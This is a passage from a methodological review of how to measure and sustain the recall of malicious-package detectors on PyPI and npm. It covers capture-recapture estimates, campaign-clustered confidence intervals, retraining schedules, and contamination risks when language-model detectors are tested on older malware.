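### Capture-recapture with two sources of reports

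Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two lists, without anyone reading more packages. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second group. If a tenth of the second group has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a design.

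For malware, let one source report n₁ malicious releases, another n₂, and both m of the same ones. The estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

A version by Douglas Chapman is less biased for small counts:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose a detector finds 160 malicious releases, other researchers find 200, and 120 are on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 266, with a 95% confidence interval of about 252 to 281, so the detector's recall is about 60%.

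That is also the share of the other researchers' finds that the detector flagged, 120 of 200, because dividing n₁ by the total from the first formula gives m / n₂. Anyone who measures recall on malware that other people found, and applies the result to all malware, therefore makes the same assumption as capture-recapture.

The assumption is that the two sources are independent, so that malware on one list is no more likely than other malware to be on the other. This usually fails because some malware is easier for everyone to find. Take a made-up feed with 200 easy and 100 hard malicious releases:

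| | Total | Detector finds | Others find | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 | 200 |
| Hard | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| Together | 300 | 200 | 200 | 166 | 241 |

Within each group the sources are independent, so the formula gives the right total. Across the whole feed, the sources overlap more than independent sources would, because both are more likely to find the easy malware. The estimated total is therefore too low, and the detector's recall appears to be 83% when it is 67%. Estimating each group's total separately would fix this, but only if the tester can tell in advance which malware is hard.

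Capture-recapture doesn't work when the two sources are similar detectors, as the PyPI results show. The model trained with disguised copies caught 246 malicious releases and the model trained without them caught 242, and 234 of these were the same. Capture-recapture would put the total at 254 and the better model's recall at 97%. But there were at least 354 malicious releases, because other people had reported 100 that both models missed.

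Early estimates of the size of the web had the same fault. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) recount in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* how researchers in 1998 estimated this size from the overlap between search engines. The engines tended to index the same pages, and a later analysis that allowed for this raised the estimate about 2.5 times.

The estimated total can also be too high. If one company's report leads PyPI to delete a package within an hour, other companies may never see it, which makes the overlap between lists too small. False reports also inflate the estimate, because they add to one list but rarely match anything on the other. Listing one release under two slightly different names has the same effect.

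Estimates from real lists of malicious packages vary widely. The table applies Chapman's formula to overlaps that Zhou and colleagues published for two research collections (Backstabber's Knife Collection and Mal-PyPI) and three industry sources (Snyk, Tianwen and Phylum).

| Sources | Packages on each list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstabber's Knife Collection, Mal-PyPI | 4,953 and 2,915 | 1,348 | 10,700 |
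| Snyk, Tianwen | 1,545 and 3,201 | 244 | 20,200 |
| Tianwen, Phylum | 3,201 and 7,311 | 539 | 43,400 |
| Snyk, Phylum | 1,545 and 7,311 | 16 | 665,000 |

The lowest estimate must be too low, because the ten sources together list at least 19,000 different packages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that research collections overlap so much because they reuse the industry's findings. The highest estimate is not believable either, because Snyk and Phylum may have covered different registries or periods. A tester should restrict both lists to the same registry and dates before comparing them.

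A statistical model can allow for some of the dependence between sources if there are at least three, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends that many. Even with three sources, the estimate can be biased. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, tested five methods on simulated data with 5,000 cases of a disease and three reporting systems. None of the methods was unbiased in all eight scenarios. In the most complex scenario, the methods that allowed for referrals between systems came within 20% to 30% of the true total.

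The only sure way to make two sources independent is to draw one of them as a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did this for breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. It combined hospital reports, which did not need to be representative, with a review of records from 200 randomly chosen patients. For packages, this means reading a random sample of releases, using the sampling designs above. Capture-recapture on existing reports takes very little effort and is worth doing as a rough check, but it should not replace a random sample.

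### A confidence interval for 246 of 354

Even if there is no undiscovered malware, 69.5% is only an estimate of how the detector would do on similar malware in another period. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured recall r on n malicious releases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 246 of 354, this gives an interval of 64.5% to 74.1%. The interval does not allow for undiscovered malware, so the true recall could be well below its lower limit.

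The interval is also too narrow because it treats the 354 releases as independent, although a detector tends to catch or miss a campaign's releases together. In the extreme case, where it always catches all or none of a campaign, each campaign provides only one observation. If campaign c has m_c releases, the effective number of observations is:

n_eff = (sum of m_c)² / (sum of m_c²)

Montaruli and colleagues did not publish the number of campaigns in autumn 2024. In spring 2025, the malware their final detector caught averaged about four releases per campaign. If every autumn campaign was that size, there were about 85 campaigns, and the interval widens to about 59–78%.

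The interval widens further when campaigns differ in size. With one campaign of 60 releases and 98 campaigns of three, the effective number is only 28, and the interval runs from about 51% to 83%. A campaign of 60 is plausible. Zhou and colleagues cite one that uploaded 5,943 packages, although Ladisa and colleagues found none larger than four on PyPI in their ten-day trial.

In practice, a detector often catches part of a campaign. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust to how similar the results within each group really are. If the detector catches x_c of the m_c releases in campaign c, and r is its overall recall on n releases, then:

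standard error = √(sum of (x_c − r × m_c)²) / n

This formula needs a fair number of campaigns. For small datasets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave more reliable intervals than methods that assume independence.

Campaigns make capture-recapture intervals too narrow, because a researcher who finds one package in a campaign often reports the rest. The limit of 3 in 1,000 from a random check still holds, because the tester picks each release at random.

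### Reporting recall by campaign

Recall per release also gives large campaigns most of the weight. In this made-up example, the detector catches 70% of the releases, mostly because it recognises one large campaign:

| Campaign | Releases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| E | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All releases | 100 | 70 | 70% |

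Averaging the five campaigns' recall gives 52%, which better indicates how the detector would do on a new campaign. The 70% is how much of this feed it caught. The clustered standard error of the 70% is 20 points, compared with 4.6 if the releases were independent. Five campaigns are too few for a firm conclusion about either figure.

The detector also caught at least one release from four of the five campaigns, or 80%. This is useful to a registry, because a reviewer who confirms one malicious release can search for its copies. But a detector has more chances to catch at least one release from a large campaign, and a single alert after 50 releases is of limited use. The tester should therefore also report how many releases each campaign published before the first alert.

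The tester has to group both the missed and the caught malware to calculate any of these figures. Montaruli and colleagues grouped only the spring releases that their detector caught, so its recall by campaign is unknown.

The result also depends on how broadly the tester defines a campaign. Zhou and colleagues automatically grouped packages with similar code, and the 2,915 packages in Mal-PyPI formed only 25 groups. Some of those groups probably combine attackers who copied the same code. Such broad groups leave few observations and a wide interval. If the groups are very narrow, near copies are treated as independent. Testers should therefore publish their grouping rule with the results.

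## What keeps recall up after deployment

A remedy for lost recall needs the same kind of test as the detector. The tester finalizes the remedy in advance, runs it on malware published afterwards, holds the false positive rate (FPR) at its previous level, and records how many labels and how much reading time the remedy requires. For malicious-package detectors, retraining has come closest to passing such a test.

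### Retraining on recent malware

When Montaruli and colleagues added PyPI releases from autumn 2024 to their training data, their better model's recall in spring 2025 rose from 70.8% to 83.3%. Labeling the new data took fairly little extra work, since the labels came from malware databases and from reading alerts, which an operator has to do anyway.

PyPI receives enough malware to repeat this often. In spring 2025 it received about 41 known malicious releases a week, or 530 a quarter, compared with 354 in the whole autumn set. But many are copies. In the PyGuard paper, Guo and colleagues found only 2,283 different pieces of malicious code in 8,543 malicious PyPI packages. At that ratio, a quarter's releases would contain about 140 different examples, so the number of new campaigns is a better guide to when to retrain than the number of new releases.

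How often to retrain is less clear. In the npm comparison, Guo and colleagues advise teams that won't retrain every quarter to switch to tools that detect behavior. None of their experiments retrained a detector, so they have no measurements to support the quarterly interval. The PyPI results don't settle the question either. The XGBoost model in *MalGuard* lost 21.3 points of recall in the first year after its training data and 5.6 more in the second, while Montaruli and colleagues' original model lost almost nothing between autumn and spring.

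Label delay limits what frequent retraining can achieve. If labels arrive D months after publication and the operator retrains every T months, the newest training data are D months old just after retraining and D + T months old just before the next round. On average:

age of newest training data = D + T/2

| Retraining interval | Labels after one week | Labels after three months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.7 months | 3.5 months |
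| Three months | 1.7 months | 4.5 months |
| One year | 6.2 months | 9 months |

With a three-month wait for labels, retraining monthly instead of quarterly makes the newest training data one month fresher. Cutting the wait to a week makes it almost three months fresher without any extra retraining. Confirmed malicious releases can go into the training data at once, but supposedly benign releases should wait, because some will turn out to be malicious.

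An operator with a dated archive can compare retraining schedules by simulating each one on past data. The operator trains on the labels that existed on a given date, scores the next month's releases, then moves forward a month and repeats, retraining only when the schedule calls for it. The threshold needs resetting after every retraining, because the same score can mean something different in the new model.

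Old malware should stay in the training data. On Android, families already established in 2013 fell to 6% of malware in 2018 and rose to 24% a year later.

### Choosing which releases to label

Databases of known malware contain only what somebody has found, so a detector retrained on them inherits their gaps. Active learning can fill some of those gaps. The detector selects the unlabelled releases whose labels should be most useful, a person labels them, and the operator retrains the detector. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the releases that score closest to the threshold.

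In the spring 2025 PyPI results, about 790 releases over 37 days scored between the thresholds for FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, and 88 of them were known malware. If the operator set the threshold for 0.1% and had someone read these releases at a minute each, the reading would take about two and a half hours a week. A random sample of 790 releases would have contained about two known malicious ones.

The yield drops quickly further down. Only 16 of the roughly 8,400 releases between the thresholds for 1% and 10% were known to be malicious, or about one in 520. Uncertainty sampling would rarely reach those 16, and it would never pick malware that the detector confidently scores as benign, so it makes sense to spend part of the reading time on random releases or on releases that a second detector flags. Reading only one release from each group of near copies also saves time.

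These counts show how much malware the reader would find, but measuring how much recall the new labels would add requires a replay. The labels are also a poor basis for estimating recall, because they cover only samples selected by the detector.

### Stable features and adaptation without labels

Some methods are designed to avoid the need for new labels by learning features that don't go out of date. TIF, a training method for Android detectors, divides the training apps into periods by date and favours features that work in every period.

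Such a method can only find features that were stable in the past. For example, attackers on npm used install scripts in 72% of the malicious releases that Guo and colleagues collected, so a search for stable features in that data might well have chosen them. But in July 2026, npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default.

Guo and colleagues also argue that tools that detect what code does are stable because attackers' goals don't change, while tools that detect how code looks are fragile. Their own results are mixed. ProfMal and GENIE both analyse what code does, yet ProfMal's recall fell sharply between 2021 and 2023, and GENIE's varied widely from one period to the next. The attackers' goals may not have changed, but the attackers reached them in ways these tools did not cover.

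Other methods adapt to new data by guessing its labels. LFreeDA, designed for Windows malware, has a model label new programs, drops the doubtful labels, and trains on the rest. The final PyPI detector's results show why this is difficult for packages. At an FPR of 0.05%, the strictest setting with published results, it raised 112 alerts in spring 2025, and 35 of them were wrong. If the operator had trained on all of the detector's own labels, nearly a third of the examples labeled malicious would have been benign. The 139 malicious releases below the threshold would have been labeled benign, which would teach the detector to keep missing them.

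Dropping doubtful guesses reduces the errors, but the malware that remains is mostly what the detector already recognises. Alam and colleagues found that Android detectors are less confident about malware than about benign apps, so a single confidence threshold for both classes would select too little malware.

EMPHunter, one of the tools in the npm comparison, works without malicious examples. It groups the install scripts of newly uploaded packages and ranks the ones that fit no group. Because it compares packages with others from the same time, it doesn't depend on old malware samples that can become outdated. When Guo and colleagues mixed each malicious release with 111 benign packages, the malicious release ranked first in 48.6% of cases and in the top ten in 80.5%.

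Those figures cover only the 5,236 malicious releases with an install script. Measured against all 6,420 malicious releases, they fall to about 40% and 66%. Reviewing the top ten also gives an FPR of 8.3%, and some release will rank first even in a batch with no malware. If attackers abandon install scripts because of npm 12, EMPHunter will find little malware.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar packages

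A detector can also reject items that look unlike its training data and leave them for a person to judge. This helped little in Kaya and colleagues' study of Windows malware on real machines, where the filter rejected 53% of the malicious traces but also 39% of the benign ones. On PyPI, even a filter that rejected 10% of releases would send a reviewer about 1,740 a week, which would take 29 hours to read at one minute each.

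Abstention can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious releases, and the operator then adds a filter that makes it abstain on 30 of them, including five it would have caught. The detector catches 55 of the other 70, so its recall on those is 79%, but it now catches only 55 of the original 100 by itself. If a reviewer reads every release on which the detector abstained and recognises all 30 malicious ones, the total rises to 85. A fair report therefore gives the total with and without the reviewer, and the number of benign releases the reviewer had to read.

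The simpler npm malware of recent years is harder to catch through abstention. A package that makes one call to start a shell looks much like an ordinary build script, so a filter for unfamiliar items is unlikely to reject it.

### The npm tools that held up

Three tools in the npm comparison kept high recall on recent malware. GuardDog caught 91.4% of the malicious releases from 2024 and 2025, Packj's static mode stayed above 97% in every period, and IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 on.

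A change in the malware explains GuardDog's result better than rule maintenance does. The share of malware that abused install hooks to avoid detection rose from 2.9% in 2023 to 9.4% in 2024 and 2025, and GuardDog has rules for that. Guo and colleagues credit maintenance and call the result the only genuine recovery, but they also say that every tool ran with fixed settings, so that differences between years reflect the malware and not updates to the tools. If the same rules ran on every year's malware, maintenance can't explain why recall was higher in one year than in another.

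The recovery may also have been small. GuardDog's recall was 89.9% over the whole dataset, so it averaged about 89% on malware from outside 2024 and 2025. Rule maintenance may still help a great deal. To test this, someone could run each old version of GuardDog on malware published after its release and compare its recall with the current version's on the same packages.

Packj's stability is worth little, since a program that flagged every package would be even more stable. Packj's static mode looks for 56 JavaScript functions and flags any package that uses one, including 86% of the benign packages.

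IntelGuard's result deserves more attention because its FPR was only about 1.5%. Combining it with GuardDog lets users choose between higher recall and fewer false alarms. The FPRs here are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Setup | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog alone | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard alone | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| Flag if either tool does | 97.4% | 3.5% |
| Flag only if both do | 86.3% | 0.4% |

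To save money, Guo and colleagues suggest running a cheap tool such as GuardDog on every package and using the language model only on the packages it flags. They present this as a way to limit the cost of flagging a package if either tool does, but it gives the last row of the table, because the language model never runs on packages GuardDog missed. That row has the lowest recall of the four, though it may be a good trade for a registry that needs very few false alarms.

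### Whether retrieved reports go out of date

To build IntelGuard's knowledge base, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026, *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*) took the names of malicious packages from OSV and searched the web for reports about each one, which gave 8,024 pages. A language model kept the 4,420 that contained malicious code with an expert's explanation, and extracted both. For each new package, IntelGuard extracts the code around sensitive calls, retrieves similar malicious code with its explanations, and asks the model whether the behavior fits the package's purpose.

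Because recall stayed steady from 2021 on, the npm comparison concludes that such retrieved examples do not age. However, the test could not have shown ageing, because it used the same knowledge base for every year. IntelGuard was already scanning PyPI in July 2025, so its reports probably run to about that time. The knowledge base used to test malware from 2021 or 2023 could therefore include reports written afterwards. A real operator in 2021 would have had only the reports published by then.

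Some of the reports may describe the test packages. The knowledge base started from OSV's list, and nearly half of the malicious releases first collected for the npm comparison came from advisories in OSV and Snyk. Such sources overlap closely. *IntelliRadar* (2024), which also collects reports from the web, found 11,386 malicious npm packages in them, and 10,160 of those were also in OSV. The comparison describes no step to remove reports about its test packages. If a report contains a test package's code, or that of a copy from the same campaign, retrieving it comes close to looking up the answer.

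The language model is another possible source of leakage. IntelGuard and SocketAI both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, whose training data extend to mid-2024 and so may include text about most of the test malware. Leakage can't easily explain IntelGuard's advantage, though, because SocketAI used the same model and did far worse.

Between July and September 2025, IntelGuard found 54 previously unreported malicious packages on PyPI, and PyPI's security team had confirmed and removed 24 of them by the time of the paper. Like other counts of new discoveries, these figures don't show how many malicious packages it missed.

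A fair test would work like this:

1. Choose a cut-off date and keep only reports published before it, in the form they had at the time.
2. Use a model released before that date. This is safer than relying on the stated end of its training data, since developers may add newer material in later stages of training.
3. Fix the prompts, examples and threshold, and turn off web search.
4. Run the system on malicious and benign packages published after the cut-off, and report recall separately for new campaigns and for those already in the reports.
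5. Repeat on the same packages with reports that end six, twelve and 24 months earlier, and once with no reports.

The last step measures ageing by comparing recall with two-year-old reports to recall with new ones. If recall is the same, retrieval doesn't age, at least over two years. If recall is lower with the old reports, the size of the drop shows how often the operator needs to add new ones. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so packages from May 2025 on would not be in its training data.

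### Why SocketAI did so much worse

IntelGuard caught 93.8% of the npm malware and SocketAI 44.4%, although they used the same model. Guo and colleagues give three reasons for SocketAI's low recall. Its second stage prompts the model to challenge its own first report, which often makes it drop a correct detection. The model also gives low scores, so real malware falls below the 0.5 threshold. And SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, so it can miss malicious code in a deep folder.

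They conclude that the entire 49-point gap comes from how each tool presents evidence to the model. This broadly fits the three reasons, but retrieval may account for only a small part of the gap. When Guo, Song and colleagues removed the retrieved explanations from IntelGuard, its accuracy fell by two or three points. Half of their test packages were malicious, so even if every extra error was a missed malicious package, recall fell by only four to six points.

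The threshold also accounts for part of the gap. SocketAI's FPR works out at 0.7%, about half of IntelGuard's. Lowering SocketAI's threshold until the two FPRs matched would raise its recall, but nobody has published the resulting recall.

Results from the makers of the original suggest that the procedure can do much better. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, some of whom work at Socket, ran a similar three-stage procedure with newer models on npm files from 2025 and 2026, and it caught between 89.4% and 90.5% of the malicious files. A single prompt asking how malicious the code was did about as well (88.5% to 92.8%) at a fraction of the cost. With two of the three models, the single prompt caught two or three percentage points more, which fits the idea that self-criticism loses some detections, but this loss is far smaller than 49 points. The test also gave the model the malicious file directly,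 so a limit of 20 files could not cause misses.

### Language models on recent packages

Language models are an attractive remedy because they don't need retraining on labelled malware. A study can show that they hold up over time only if it tests them on malware published after the model was released. Two small studies are relevant here. *Mind the Gap* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on PyPI packages. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write test programs that exercise a package in a sandbox.

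| Study | Test malware | Newer than the model? | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (MalTotal) | 260 packages from after January 2025 | Yes | 90.4–92.6% |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (CASHEWS) | npm files, January 2025 to July 2026 | Not for DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly for GPT-5 nano | 88.5–92.8% |
| Guo and colleagues (PyGuard) | PyPI uploads, March to June 2024 | Mostly not | Not known |
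| Lopatkin and colleagues (MOLOT) | Validation packages | No date split described | 92.3% Python, 90.8% JavaScript |
| Ryan and colleagues | 10 PyPI packages | Unclear | F1 of 0.99 for GPT-4.1 |
| Jandali and colleagues (Preflight) | Four incidents | At least two are older | Four of four |

Of these detectors, only MalTotal has been directly compared on older and newer malware. It extracts the code that affects sensitive operations and passes it to a language model to judge. Zhao and colleagues tested it with two models on malware from before May 2024 and on 260 packages released after both models.

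| Model and language | Recall, older packages | Recall, newer packages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o, Python | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, JavaScript | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o, JavaScript | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Recall fell in three cases out of four, by six points at most. With about 130 newer packages in each language, the margin of error is roughly five points, and wider if many packages share a campaign. Zhao and colleagues say that the models may have seen some of the older packages in training, which would explain a small advantage on them. The older packages also came from MalwareBench and the newer ones from Datadog's collection, so if Datadog's malware is easier to recognise, the results could hide a larger loss. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a language model can keep most of its recall on malware it has never seen. The same test on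 a live feed, at a fixed FPR, would provide much stronger evidence.

The CASHEWS dataset has the most recent malware, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues removed copies from the same campaign, so a few large campaigns could not inflate recall. The single prompt's FPR was at most 0.5%. But the version of DeepSeek V4 Flash they used dates from July 31, 2026, after nearly all the test files, so it could have been trained on them, and they don't report results by month. GPT-5 nano came out in August 2025, so separate results for files after that date would show how well it detects malware it could not have seen in training. The dataset also leaves out attacks with no malicious JavaScript, such as a lone command in package.json.

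The models missed a much larger share of the malware in large files than in new ones. In files of more than 25,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), they caught only 59.6% to 71.7% of it. Many of these files were too long for the models to read at all, and the researchers rightly counted unread malware as missed. Attackers can exploit this limit. In June 2026, attackers hid malicious code in the npm package ai-sdk-ollama as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers, which made the file 4.5 megabytes.

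CASHEWS shortens large files before the model reads them by decoding hidden text, removing code that seems irrelevant and abbreviating long strings. If the result is still too long, the model reads the three most suspicious parts. This raised recall on these files to between 77.7% and 84.3%. But on the full dataset, shortening lowered the three-stage procedure's recall from 89.5% to 85.6% with GPT-5 nano, so it is best used only on files that need it.

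The PyGuard and MOLOT results provide less evidence about ageing. Almost all of PyGuard's live run took place before its main model's training cutoff. MOLOT's developers trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on labelled packages, so MOLOT can go out of date like any other trained classifier. Its two-month live trial can't show whether it has, because reviewers found every flagged package to be benign and the paper reports no check for malware among the unflagged packages.

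In the 13-model comparison, GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect, but the test had only ten malicious packages, and a model could catch all ten and still have a true recall of 69%. Ryan and colleagues also chose benign packages of at most 260 lines, so the test avoided the problem of large files. The average F1 of all the models was 0.57. Adding fixed examples to the prompt lowered the average from 0.65 to 0.21, close to the 0.18 from flagging everything, though GPT-4.1 was unaffected. If examples help IntelGuard, it may be because it retrieves ones that resemble the package, or because its model is better at using them.

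Preflight avoids part of the contamination problem because its model only writes the test programs, and fixed rules determine the verdict. It flagged all four incidents, including the litellm attack when the test used the affected part of the library, and none of 100 benign packages. Four incidents are too few for a useful recall figure, and one of the four verdicts is doubtful. Two critical findings are enough for a "malicious" verdict. The package DurableTask had three, all network addresses, but two belonged to the sandbox itself. Without those two, the verdict would have been "suspicious".

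Jandali and colleagues tested two of the attacks both by importing the package and by calling the functions that a real program would use. Both attacks appeared only when they called the functions. A detector whose sandbox only installs and imports packages would miss such malware, even if it were trained on recent data.
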